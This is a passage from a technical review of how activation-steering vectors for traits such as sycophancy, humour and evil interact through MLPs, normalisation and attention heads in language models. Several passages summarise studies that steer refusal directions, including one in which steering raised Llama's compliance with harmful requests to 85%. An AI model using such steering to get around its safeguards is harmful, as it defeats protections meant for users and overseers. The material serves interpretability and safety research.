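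Spillover depends on the dose in the same way. On the neutral prompt, it begins above a dose of 1.5, so finding none at a dose of 1 does not rule it out at a dose of 2.

A threshold can also separate directions that overlap. For example, a neuron that responds only to the first coordinate, with a threshold of 0.8, outputs 0.2 for the trait 1 direction $(1, 0)$. It outputs 0 for the trait 2 direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ because 0.6 is below the threshold, even though the cosine between the two directions is 0.6. The residual stream still carries the overlap past the neuron, so the separation helps only if later layers detect trait 1 from the neuron's output.

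This separation also depends on the dose. At a dose of 2, the outputs are 1.2 and 0.4, a ratio of one third, and the ratio approaches 0.6 as the dose grows. For this neuron, the cosine predicts spillover poorly at the moderate doses where steering works best and accurately only at doses that would probably ruin the text.

### Gated and bilinear MLPs

Many current models use a more elaborate unit. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models built with SwiGLU, a gated MLP in which each hidden unit takes two weighted sums of its input and multiplies them. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives the formula as

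$$\text{SwiGLU}(x) = \text{SiLU}(W_g x) \odot (W_u x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Call one unit's two readings the gate, $p = w \cdot x$, and the value, $q = m \cdot x$, so that the unit computes $f(p)\,q$ with $f$ the SiLU function. The cross term between $v_1$ and $v_2$ is now

$$\alpha\beta \Big[ f'(p)\big( (w \cdot v_1)(m \cdot v_2) + (w \cdot v_2)(m \cdot v_1) \big) + f''(p)\, q\, (w \cdot v_1)(w \cdot v_2) \Big].$$

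The part multiplied by $f'(p)$ can be nonzero even without curvature in $f$. Two orthogonal directions therefore interact whenever the gate responds to one and the value to the other, even far above the threshold, where SiLU is almost a straight line.

The clearest example is the bilinear MLP, which has no activation function. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) shows that every output of such a layer is a sum of products of pairs of inputs. For any read direction $r$, the score is therefore $x^\top Q x$, where $Q$ is a symmetric matrix computed directly from the weights. The interaction between $v_1$ and $v_2$ is then exactly $2\alpha\beta\, v_1^\top Q v_2$ for all doses $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

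In two dimensions, a unit with gate weights $(1, 0)$ and value weights $(0, 1)$ outputs $x_1 x_2$. An input of 1 along either direction alone gives 0, and an input of 1 along both gives 1. Steering trait 1 by $\alpha$ changes the output by $\alpha x_2$, so the effect is proportional to the amount of trait 2 on the prompt and reverses sign when $x_2$ is negative.

Pearce and colleagues found a unit of this kind in a trained six-layer bilinear language model. It is an output feature that becomes active after a negation such as "not" and reverses the sentiment of the next word. Negation features and negative-sentiment features interact strongly to produce it, but each has a negligible effect alone. The feature's $Q$ has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. The product $x_1 x_2$ has the same structure, with eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.5, because it equals $\tfrac14(x_1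 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1 - x_2)^2$. An input along only one axis adds equally to both squares, so they cancel.

An approximation that used only those two eigenvectors correlated at 0.66 with the feature's actual activation. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked the circuit, so it shows that training can produce such interactions but not how common they are. SwiGLU models should be able to learn such interactions too, but their activation function makes them harder to identify from the weights.

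### Thresholds in trained models

Apart from the negation circuit, the results so far are derivations that hold for any MLP of the stated form. How strongly real neurons couple trait directions has to be measured.

Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, measured where the thresholds in trained models come from. In Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with GELU neurons, the median neuron has a positive input at only 7.6% of token positions, against 48% in an untrained copy. A neuron's average pre-activation (its input before $f$ acts) over a body of text is exactly $w_k \cdot \bar{x} + b_k$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average MLP input and $b_k$ is the explicit bias. Neurons are mostly off because of the first term, not the bias. At layer 10, the median neuron gets −1.23 from $w_k \cdot \bar{x}$ and −0.02 from $b_k$. The first term was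 larger in magnitude for more than 99.9% of neurons in the middle layers.

Tuomi then intervened on the stream's component along this average direction, which the paper calls the reference, and counted activations above 0.5 on 39 documents. At layer 10, about 1% of activations exceeded 0.5 at baseline.

| Component along the reference at layer 10 | Share of activations above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Removed | 9.7% |
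| Halved | 3.4% |
| Unchanged | 1.05% |
| Doubled | about 0.15% |
| Unchanged, with an equal amount subtracted along a random direction | 1.2% |

Moving the component onto a random direction, which kept the stream's length about the same, increased firing almost as much as removing the component did, so direction matters here as well as size. Removing the reference had a similar effect in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose SwiGLU gates have no bias parameter. In a scan of eight models, the two OPT models were the exceptions, because a bias in their layer normalisation cancels the reference.

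Tuomi did not test trait vectors, so the following account of steering is an inference. A steering vector with a component along the reference would shift the thresholds of most neurons. If $v_1$ weakens the reference, neurons that respond to $v_2$ will fire on more prompts, and the two traits will interact even if $v_1$ and $v_2$ are orthogonal. A difference of means should cancel most of the reference, because both sets of replies contain it. Some could remain if the trait changes the kind of text the model writes, since the references estimated on prose and on code have a cosine of only 0.76 to 0.84.

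Such a shift may not carry far through the layers. After Tuomi removed the component at layer 6, later layers gradually rebuilt it, and firing in those layers was undisturbed. When a model is steered at one layer, as is usual, the MLPs just after the injection are probably the main concern.

### How much of a steering effect passes through MLPs

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* isolated the MLP's contribution for vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning. The study steered Qwen2.5-Math-7B just before its final layer, so the vector passed through only one attention block and one MLP before the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final activation into token scores. When injected after the attention block instead, the vector kept over half of its accuracy gain, and about 70% in Llama 3.1 8B. When injected after the whole layer, it did about as well as a vector trained for that position,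 which acts on the unembedding alone.

Those shares overstate the MLP's contribution, because some of the surviving gain comes from the unembedding. The scores for separately trained vectors are more informative. On Qwen, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was 14.3% without steering and 29.4% with a vector at the last layer's output. A vector trained to act just after the final attention block scored 38.8%. The only extra component it could use was the final MLP, so that MLP accounts for roughly nine points. This second vector also encouraged words about the process of solving, such as "calculations" instead of "solution". The paper did not test any unrelated behaviour, so its results show that an MLP can change a vector's effect on the output, but not how much spillover occurs.

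In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B with vectors that make a model refuse or comply, and tested them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. While steering, they subtracted the vector from the input of the MLPs but left it in the residual stream. This moved the compliance rate back toward its unsteered level by 45 percentage points on average, with a range from 23 to 76. On Llama, steering had raised compliance with harmful requests to 85%, and the subtraction lowered it to 9%. The subtraction removes only the vector's direct effect on the MLPs, which still receive the changes it caused in the outputs of earlier layers.

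Cheng and colleagues also compared refusal vectors from three extraction methods on Gemma and Llama. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet about 90% or more of the connections that carried one vector's effect also carried another's. A circuit found with one vector worked well for the others, while random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect. This is good evidence that vectors with a low cosine can act through the same components. It is weaker evidence about neurons, because the analysis treats each MLP as a single node, and two vectors could act through different neurons in the same MLP.

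### Tracing a vector through MLP features

None of these studies follows a character-trait vector through individual neurons, and Cheng and colleagues leave the inside of the MLPs to later work. The closest study is *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which injected vectors for concepts such as "bread" at layer 37 of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model detected the injection in 39.0% of trials, with no false positives. Replacing the layer 45 MLP's output with its unsteered average cut detection to 24.2%, the largest drop from any layer's MLP.

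The study used transcoders, networks that approximate an MLP's output as a sum of learned features. Some of these features push the model toward answering "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Strong positive or negative steering suppresses them. Resetting the top 200 to their unsteered activity reduced detection of injections from 39.5% to 10.1%. Hundreds of thousands of weaker features, mostly in earlier layers, each respond to particular injected directions and suppress the "No" features. Different concepts activate different early features, but these affect the same later ones.

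The detection of injected concept vectors shows a nonlinear coupling that the cosine cannot predict. For 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model detects readily, the researchers separately injected the difference between the two concept vectors and its negative. In 23.3% of pairs, both triggered detection, even though they have a cosine of −1 and to first order should have opposite effects. Three mutually orthogonal directions taken from the concept vectors also each triggered detection.

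How far this extends to personality is uncertain. Noticing a disturbance benefits from responding to many directions at once, and a trait such as politeness may depend on fewer. Some evidence also suggests that attention matters more for traits. *Steering at the Source* (2026) extracted persona vectors separately from the output of each attention block and each MLP. The persona direction in the residual stream changed sharply after the attention block at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and at layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering layer by layer confirmed that these attention blocks matter. In earlier layers, neighbouring attention blocks and MLPs had persona vectors pointing in opposite directions, which suggests that the MLPs there partly cancel what attention adds.

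## How layer normalisation and attention couple trait directions

The MLP formulas held the scale of the normalised input fixed, but steering usually changes that scale. A vector added to the residual stream usually changes the stream's length, and every MLP and attention block reads the stream through a normalisation step. Two orthogonal trait directions can therefore affect each other before any neuron acts. Attention can also couple them. A head may turn one direction into another as it copies information between tokens, and steering may change which tokens the head copies from.

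### Normalisation at small doses

Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant, its gain. As Vu and Nguyen (2025) describe in *Angular Steering*, the division moves every activation onto a sphere of fixed radius, and the gains stretch the sphere into a fixed ellipsoid. Ignoring the gains and the radius, RMSNorm replaces an activation $x$ with $\hat{x} = x / \lVert x \rVert$, which keeps the direction and discards the length.

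Now add $\alpha v$ to $x$, with $v$ of length one. The length of the sum initially grows at a rate of $v \cdot \hat{x}$ per unit of dose, so the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\frac{x + \alpha v}{\lVert x + \alpha v \rVert}\bigg|_{\alpha = 0} = \frac{v}{\lVert x \rVert} - \frac{(v \cdot \hat{x})\, x}{\lVert x \rVert^2} = \frac{v - (v \cdot \hat{x})\,\hat{x}}{\lVert x \rVert}.$$

The Jacobian of the normalisation step is therefore $(I - \hat{x}\hat{x}^\top)/\lVert x \rVert$. It removes the part of $v$ that lies along $x$, since lengthening $x$ does not turn it, and divides the rest by the length of $x$. If a later component reads the result along a direction $b$, also of length one, its reading changes by about

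$$\alpha \, \frac{b \cdot v - (b \cdot \hat{x})(v \cdot \hat{x})}{\lVert x \rVert}.$$

The cosine test measures only $b \cdot v$. When $b$ and $v$ are orthogonal, the second term is still nonzero if both directions overlap the current activation. Suppose $\lVert x \rVert = 10$, $b \cdot \hat{x} = 0.3$ and $v \cdot \hat{x} = 0.4$. The reading along $b$ starts at 0.300 and falls by about 0.012 per unit of dose. A dose of 1 lowers it to 0.287, and a dose of −1 raises it to 0.311.

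Each unit of $v$ changes the reading along $v$ itself by $[1 - (v \cdot \hat{x})^2]/\lVert x \rVert$, so the unwanted change here is 14% as large as the intended one. If both overlaps were 0.1, it would be 1%. At small doses, this coupling is probably minor unless the activation already expresses both traits strongly or both vectors share a component with the large average activation that Tuomi measured.

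The Jacobian is also symmetric. If the model reads each trait along the direction that writes it, a single normalisation step couples trait 1 to trait 2 exactly as strongly as trait 2 to trait 1. Such a step cannot by itself produce pairs like thoroughness and disclosure of uncertainty, whose two couplings have opposite signs.

The gains also change the angles between vectors. With gains of 1 and 2, the orthogonal vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ become $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$, whose cosine is −0.6. Later components are trained on the stretched vectors, so the change in angle need not cause spillover, but a cosine computed before the gains are applied can differ a lot from one computed after.

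### Larger doses and saturation

At larger doses, normalisation couples directions even when the steering vector is orthogonal to the activation. If $\lVert x \rVert = 10$ and $x \cdot b = 3$ as before, but $v$ is orthogonal to both $x$ and $b$, the first-order change in the reading along $b$ is zero. A dose of 5, however, increases the activation's length to $\sqrt{10^2 + 5^2} \approx 11.18$ while its dot product with $b$ stays at 3, so the reading falls from 0.300 to 0.268.

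| Dose | Reading along $v$ | Reading along $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 0.447 | 0.268 |
| 10 | 0.707 | 0.212 |
| 20 | 0.894 | 0.134 |
| 50 | 0.981 | 0.059 |

A dose of −5 also gives 0.268, because the length depends on the square of the dose, so steering either toward or away from a trait would weaken $b$. Every other direction orthogonal to $v$ loses the same 11%, so their proportions to one another do not change. A component that compares two of them would give the same answer as before, but a neuron that needs a reading of at least 0.28 would switch off. Bas and Novak found that coherence fell throughout as the dose increased, which fits a general weakening of this kind, though they did not test for it.

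The reading along $v$ flattens out as the dose grows. The first 10 units raise it by 0.707 and the next 40 by only 0.274. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove a version of this for a whole transformer. The vector entering the final normalisation is $h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$, where $h$ is the stream at the injection layer and $R(\alpha)$ is everything the later layers add. Each later layer reads a normalised input, whose size cannot grow with the dose, so $R(\alpha)$ stays bounded while $\alpha v$ grows without limit. At a large enough dose, the logits depend only on the normalised $v$, so the model predicts the same next tokens whatever the prompt.

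This matches their experiments on eleven language models, where prediction error on a million tokens of web text rose roughly with the square of the dose near zero and levelled off at large doses. With the sycophancy vector at a dose of 200, the most likely next tokens included "brilliant", "superior" and "admiring".

In this limit, a reading along $b$ at the final normalisation tends to $b \cdot v$, the cosine between the two directions. The cosine therefore predicts the final readings almost exactly at doses so high that the text is useless.

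Moderate doses are harder to analyse. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use a simplified model that assigns each context a vector and maps it directly to logits, without layers or normalisation, and treats each concept as a separate set of tokens. In this model, as the dose rises, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens outside the target concept peak at smaller doses than tokens inside it. An off-target token can therefore gain probability at a low dose and lose it at a high one, so a test at one dose may not predict even the sign of the spillover at another.

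Real concepts share tokens, and the simplified model leaves out the effects described in this section and the last, so its prediction about off-target tokens is suggestive at best. The warning about measurement applies more widely. If off-target tokens become more likely but stay too rare to appear in sampled replies, a judge will detect no change.

### Rotating the activation instead

Vu and Nguyen point out that adding $\alpha v$ to an activation $x$ before a normalisation step rotates the normalised activation $\hat{x}$ toward $v$, in the plane that contains both. Because this rotation turns the whole activation, it weakens everything the activation contains. They propose rotating only the part of the activation that lies in a fixed plane containing the trait direction and one other axis $u$. This keeps the rest of the activation and the activation's total length the same.

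In the example above, suppose the part of $x$ in the plane has length 4 and lies along $u$. Rotating it by 90 degrees raises the reading along $v$ to 0.4 and, if $b$ is orthogonal to the plane, leaves the reading along $b$ at 0.300. Adding $v$ instead requires a dose of about 4.4 to reach the same reading along $v$, which lowers the reading along $b$ to 0.275. But the rotation also lowers the reading along $u$ from 0.4 to 0, which changes any trait that overlaps $u$, and no angle can raise the reading along $v$ above 0.4.

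An angle is also easier to choose than the length of an added vector. Activations in Qwen2.5-7B grow much longer from layer to layer, so adding the same vector rotates an early activation more than a late one, whereas a given angle is the same amount of rotation at every layer.

Rotation removes the dilution that normalisation causes, but the MLPs and attention heads in later layers still process the rotated activation and can couple traits as before. Vu and Nguyen report strong control of refusal with little loss of general ability. They measured ability with six benchmarks of 100 questions each, on subjects such as mathematics, common sense and truthfulness, which would not reveal a change in warmth or flattery. Benchmarks can also miss incoherence. *Steering at the Source* found that scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, moved by no more than 0.5% for five of six persona vectors,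 even at doses where the replies were incoherent.

### A normalisation step that blocks a vector

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports that a normalisation step weakened a steering vector in a trained model. Most of the paper's reasoning vectors for Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised mathematical accuracy by similar amounts, whichever layer they were added to, but those at layers 23 and 24 helped less. Accuracy was 14.3% without steering and about 21% with the vector at either of those layers, compared with 35.5% at layer 22 and 38.2% at layer 25.

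To find the cause, the researchers trained further vectors at each point between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25. A vector added just after layer 25's input normalisation recovered most of the lost accuracy, so passing through that step evidently caused the loss. Based on the formula above, the useful direction may have overlapped the activation, or the activation may have been very long, but the study did not distinguish between these explanations. Llama 3.1 8B showed no such dip, so a loss like this depends on the model and the layer.

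If the same obstacle affected a trait vector, the vector would have less effect on its own trait and less spillover onto other traits, but a cosine measured at layer 24 would not change.

### What attention heads copy

An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing a query from the current token with a key from the earlier one (the query-key route). It copies information from those tokens through separate weights (the value route).

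Let $x_s$ be the normalised activation at position $s$, and let $A_{ts}$ be the weight that position $t$ gives to position $s$. These weights sum to 1 over $s$. The head adds $\sum_s A_{ts} W x_s$ to the stream at $t$, where $W$ is a fixed matrix that combines the head's value and output weights. If an operator adds $\alpha v$ at every position, the output becomes

$$\sum_s A'_{ts} W (x_s + \alpha v) = \sum_s A'_{ts} W x_s + \alpha W v \sum_s A'_{ts} = \sum_s A'_{ts} W x_s + \alpha W v,$$

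where $A'$ is the attention pattern under steering. The vector contributes $\alpha W v$ whatever the pattern is. For trait $j$, the value route adds $\alpha \, r_j \cdot W v_i$ to the first-order effect, and nothing in that product depends on the angle between $v_i$ and $v_j$.

A head with $W = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0.8 & 0\end{pmatrix}$ produces the coupling of 0.8 in the first two-dimensional example. The head produces this coupling on every prompt, whereas a ReLU neuron can produce it only on prompts that activate the neuron. Spillover through the value route should therefore be more consistent across prompts, and easier to predict with a single matrix, than spillover through MLP thresholds.

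Normalisation divides the steered activation at each position $s$ by its length, so the contribution becomes $\alpha W v \sum_s A'_{ts} c_s$, where $c_s$ is one over that length. Cheng and colleagues show that the contribution keeps the direction $Wv$, but its size now depends on the attention weights.

The result also assumes steering at every position. Some studies, including *Steering at the Source*, add the vector only to the reply tokens. A head that gives 30% of its attention to the reply then contributes $0.3\,\alpha W v$, and that share of attention can change as the reply grows.

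### Where attention heads look

Before the softmax, the function that turns scores into weights summing to 1, the score between positions $t$ and $s$ is $x_t^\top M x_s$. The matrix $M$ combines the head's query and key weights. Adding $\alpha v$ at both positions gives

$$(x_t + \alpha v)^\top M (x_s + \alpha v) = x_t^\top M x_s + \alpha\, x_t^\top M v + \alpha\, v^\top M x_s + \alpha^2\, v^\top M v.$$

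The second and fourth terms are the same for every $s$, so they add the same number to all the scores and leave the softmax weights unchanged. Only $\alpha \, v^\top M x_s$ changes the attention pattern. In effect, the steering vector acts as an extra query and draws attention to the tokens whose keys match it. These tokens are the same for every position $t$, since the term does not contain $x_t$.

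Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a user's stated opinion and the user's question. If steering toward agreeableness with $v$ raises the opinion's attention score by 1, the weights become 0.73 and 0.27. The head copies more of the opinion, and the reply may become more sycophantic. This spillover could occur even if the agreeableness and sycophancy directions were orthogonal, because the shift in attention depends on how $v$ matches the opinion's key. The shift would not occur on a prompt with no stated opinion.

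The cancellation is not exact in current models. Llama, Qwen and Gemma use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text, so the second and fourth terms vary with the distance between $t$ and $s$. Differences in length between positions have a similar effect. Steering only the reply disrupts the cancellation more, because the extra terms then apply to the reply tokens but not to the prompt, which shifts attention between them.

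### Which route carries refusal steering

In the refusal experiment that tested the MLPs, Cheng and colleagues also measured the two attention routes by freezing them one at a time. For each new token, they ran the model without steering and stored its attention weights. They then ran it with steering, substituted the stored weights at every layer, and took the next token from that run. They froze the value vectors (what each head reads from a token before copying it) in the same way. They also subtracted only the steering vector from the value inputs, as they had for the MLPs.

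| Intervention while steering | Average loss of effect | Range over models and request types |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze attention weights | 9 points | 3 to 15 |
| Freeze value vectors | 64 points | 47 to 96 |
| Subtract the steering vector from value inputs | 47 points | 17 to 86 |

The losses are in percentage points of the compliance rate. Steering for refusal works mainly by changing what attention heads copy (the value route), and the steering vector's direct contribution accounts for nearly three quarters of that route's effect.

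Their analysis of the model's connections supports this. They scored every connection from one component to a later one by its effect on the steered reply, and 8 to 11% of the connections recovered 85% of the effect. Almost none of the most important ones led into queries or keys. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* found the same for reasoning vectors in the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Steering the input to the queries or keys of any one head did little, while steering the values of a single head recovered the full gain that attention provides. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, no single head or route explained the gain.

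If most of a vector's effect passes through fixed matrices, a linear forecast of spillover has a good chance of working. But Cheng and colleagues scored only refusal, the trait they were steering, and they acknowledge that their results may be specific to it. A change in attention that lowers the target trait's score by 9 points might affect another trait far more, especially one like sycophancy that depends on something the user said.

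For each important head, they also listed the vocabulary tokens that the copied direction $Wv$ promotes most. One of the vectors for Gemma 2 2B, which they had trained on examples of the desired replies, promoted only unrelated tokens when read directly. After passing through particular heads, the same vector promoted words such as "prohibition", "forbidding" and "never". The heads mapped it to directions that the output layer could use but that would not show up in a comparison at the injection layer.

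Setting 85 to 96% of the vector's entries to zero, depending on the model, preserved most of its effect on refusal. The remaining entries partly overlapped across extraction methods. The entries that did little for refusal still count toward a cosine.

### Three heads for persona and style

Attention may matter even more for persona traits. *Steering at the Source* examined the attention block where persona vectors change sharply in Qwen2.5-7B, and the corresponding block in Llama 3.1 8B. It split each block's output into the contributions of its heads, then scored each head by the dot product between its own contribution to the persona vector and the persona vector of the whole block.

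In each model, the same three attention heads scored highest for all six traits tested: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and a helpless "loser" persona. With a system prompt meant to elicit a trait, zeroing the high-scoring heads sharply lowered the trait score, while zeroing random heads did not. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed about the same.

The study then compared five places to steer, from the full residual stream to these three heads alone. For each, it computed the average trait score attainable while coherence stayed at 80 or more out of 100. Steering the three heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 conditions on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. In making Qwen more humorous, steering the heads scored 60.7, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream after the MLP. The three exceptions on Llama were increasing evil, sycophancy and hallucination, where steering the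 residual stream just after the attention block worked better.

The researchers attribute the advantage to avoiding noise, because a difference of means taken from the whole residual stream may include much that is unrelated to the persona. A fixed matrix maps each head's output into the stream, so steering three heads is equivalent to adding one vector to the stream after the attention block. Later layers process this vector in the same way as one added directly to the stream at that point, so the improvement over steering the stream there must come from the choice of vector.

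The study never scored one trait while steering another, so it doesn't show whether steering these heads would reduce spillover. Steering them could even increase it. If the same three heads carry evil, humour and sycophancy, vectors confined to those few heads may interfere with each other more. Larger models may differ, since heads of this kind appeared in several layers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many MLPs.

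### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also reduce spillover that earlier layers create. Interpretability researchers call it self-repair when later components offset an intervention on earlier ones.

Return to the first two-dimensional example, in which $J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}$ and steering trait 1 raises trait 2 by 0.8. Suppose a later head responds to trait 1 and writes −0.6 along trait 2. Multiplying the two Jacobians gives

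$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ -0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.2 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The spillover falls to 0.2, but steering trait 2 directly still works at full strength. Measuring trait 2 between the two components would overestimate the final spillover by a factor of four.

A different head might respond to trait 2 itself and cancel three quarters of it. The spillover again falls to 0.2, but steering with trait 2's own vector now raises trait 2 by only 0.25. The spillover is still 0.8 times that direct effect, so this head makes trait 2 harder to change from any source but does not change the coupling.

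Normalisation also compensates when an intervention shortens the stream. In the earlier example where $v \cdot \hat{x} = 0.4$, a dose of −5 raises the reading along $b$ from 0.300 to 0.325, which could offset part of a loss elsewhere.

Compensation probably weakens as the dose grows, because a head's inputs are normalised and its output has a maximum size. If the head in the matrix example can remove at most 2 units of trait 2, the spillover is 0.2 at a dose of 1 and 2 at a dose of 5. At a dose of 10 it is 6, three times the value predicted by scaling up linearly from a dose of 1.

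There is little evidence that real models do this to traits. Cheng and colleagues found one head in Gemma 2 2B, L17H6, that pushed against the steered behaviour. The direction it copied promoted no coherent set of words, but the opposite direction promoted words about harm, so the head was removing the concept that other heads were adding. They suggest that representing a concept well in some heads may force others to represent its opposite. *Steering at the Source* also reports heads whose contributions opposed the persona vector, and suggests that they may protect coherence. Steering these heads too worsened the results, lowering the humour score on Qwen from 60.7 to 41.1.

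Both cases concern the trait under steering, and neither study measured compensation for spillover onto another trait. The closest parallel is Tuomi's finding that later layers rebuilt the average component, a direction that nearly all text shares, after he removed it. A researcher could test directly for compensation for spillover with the freezing method, by holding one later head's output at its unsteered value while steering trait 1. If trait 2 then changed more than it did without the freezing, the head had been compensating.

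## Steering two traits at once

If the layers after the injection were linear, the effects of two steering vectors would add up exactly. An operator can check this by steering with each vector alone and then with both. Let $E(a)$ be a model's average score on some trait when the operator adds vector $a$, and let $E(0)$ be its score without steering. The joint effect of $a$ and $b$ differs from the sum of their separate effects by

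$$I = E(a+b) - E(a) - E(b) + E(0).$$

This quantity is the interaction, $I$. If the score is a linear function of the added vector, $I$ is zero for every pair, so a reliably nonzero $I$ means that something between the injection layer and the score is nonlinear.

### What the angle does not determine

Overlapping vectors can pass this additivity test even when each one spills over into the other's trait. Suppose a warmth vector and a politeness vector have a cosine of 0.6 and the model is linear. The warmth vector raises warmth by 10 points and politeness by 6, and the politeness vector raises politeness by 10 and warmth by 6. Together they raise each trait by 16 points, so $I = 0$ for both. A pass means that the single-vector measurements already account for any spillover.

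Two steering vectors can interact even when they are orthogonal. For example, the ReLU neuron with a threshold of 1.5 gives $I = 0.5$ for $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$.

For small doses, $I \approx a^\top H b$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the added vector. The MLP cross term is one contribution to $H$. As with that term, the cosine predicts $I$ for every pair only if the matrix is a multiple of the identity. Even two identical vectors have no interaction if the score rises linearly with the dose, because $I$ then measures the curvature of the score along their shared direction, which is zero.

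The choice of score also affects $I$. Suppose a judge rates the unsteered replies at 50 out of 100, and one vector alone raises the rating to 85 and the other to 80. If the effects added, the combined rating would be 115, which is above the maximum, so $I$ is at most −15 even if the activations add perfectly. The difference between two logits avoids this problem because it has no ceiling.

### 171 pairs of traits

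Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, including evil, sycophancy, humour and the Big Five, in Qwen3-8B. They added both traits' vectors at layer 20, each at a dose of 2.5, and compared each trait's score with the highest score it reached when they steered with its vector alone.

They had already sorted the 19 traits into two groups. A natural trait scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points from it. A steerable trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10 points. Three traits were natural and 16 were steerable.

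A pair is constructive if both traits score at least 50 and neither loses more than 20 points compared with steering it alone. It is dominant if one trait scores at least 50 while the other loses more than 20, and destructive if both lose more than 20.

| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Average sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 | 171.5 |
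| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 | 118.9 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71.0 |

All 40 destructive pairs consist of two steerable traits, such as evil with sarcastic or angry with evil. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a natural trait acts as an anchor. That is plausible, but the 51 pairs that include a natural trait cover only three natural traits. A trait that scores highly by default also doesn't need its vector to stay high.

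The cosine between the two directions did not predict a pair's outcome. It averaged 0.13 for constructive pairs, −0.02 for dominant pairs and 0.24 for destructive pairs. The dominant pairs were the closest to orthogonal on average, but in each of them one trait lost more than 20 points.

Destructive pairs may have a higher average cosine partly because vectors that point in more similar directions have a longer sum. The sum of two equally long vectors is 1.57 times as long as either one at a cosine of 0.24, and 1.41 times as long at a cosine of zero. The difference is modest, but at a dose of 2.5 per vector it may be enough to make the text incoherent.

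These categories do not measure the interaction directly. Writing the scores on trait $a$ as above, the loss that Zeng and colleagues measure is

$$E(a) - E(a+b) = -[E(b) - E(0)] - I.$$

The first term is ordinary spillover from $b$ onto trait $a$, which a linear model can produce. If an anger vector lowers sycophancy by 30 points and a sycophancy vector lowers anger by 30 points, the pair is destructive even though $I = 0$. Zeng and colleagues also ran no control with random vectors of the same length, as they acknowledge, so some collapses could come from the length of the added vectors alone.

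### Four ways to combine two vectors

If overlap between vectors caused the losses, removing the overlap should reduce them. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested this along with other methods. They extracted vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone, rhyme or emoji, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each vector they searched two layers and a range of doses for the highest trait score that kept coherence at 75 or more out of 100. They then combined two vectors in four ways:

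- **Orthogonalised:** subtract from the second vector its component along the first, then add both at their tuned doses.
- **Different layers:** add each vector at its own layer.
- **Tuned mean:** multiply each vector by its tuned dose and add the average.
- **Unit norm:** scale both vectors to length one and add their average at a single shared dose.

The table shows the change in average trait score compared with steering one trait alone, which gave average scores of about 76 on Qwen and 72 on Llama.

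| Method | Qwen: change in score | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change in score | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Orthogonalising the two directions did not clearly help. It did slightly worse than steering the traits at different layers on Qwen and slightly better on Llama, and both gaps are about as large as the standard errors. This is weak evidence that overlap was not the main problem, because the method applies only when both traits share a tuned layer and is otherwise identical to the different-layers method. Subbiah and colleagues also did not test a plain sum of the directions at one layer, which would be the natural comparison.

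The methods differ in dose as well as geometry. Orthogonalising keeps the first vector at its full tuned dose and the second close to its own, while the tuned mean halves both. Tuning had picked the strongest dose that kept the text coherent, so each vector was probably near its limit even when applied alone.

Subbiah and colleagues then combined up to four vectors on email and summary tasks. Trait expression fell with every method as they added vectors, and most methods produced none by the fourth. This is partly due to averaging. Averaging four unit-norm vectors gives each a quarter of the shared dose, and if the vectors are orthogonal, their average is half as long as a single vector. Coherence under this method rose as they added vectors, as expected from weaker steering.

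### Rotation instead of addition

The cosine also ignores the lengths of the vectors. According to *ORBIT*, the longest trait vector in Llama 3.2 3B was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times as long at layer 14, and which trait had the longest vector varied by layer. In a plain sum, the longest vector can outweigh the others.

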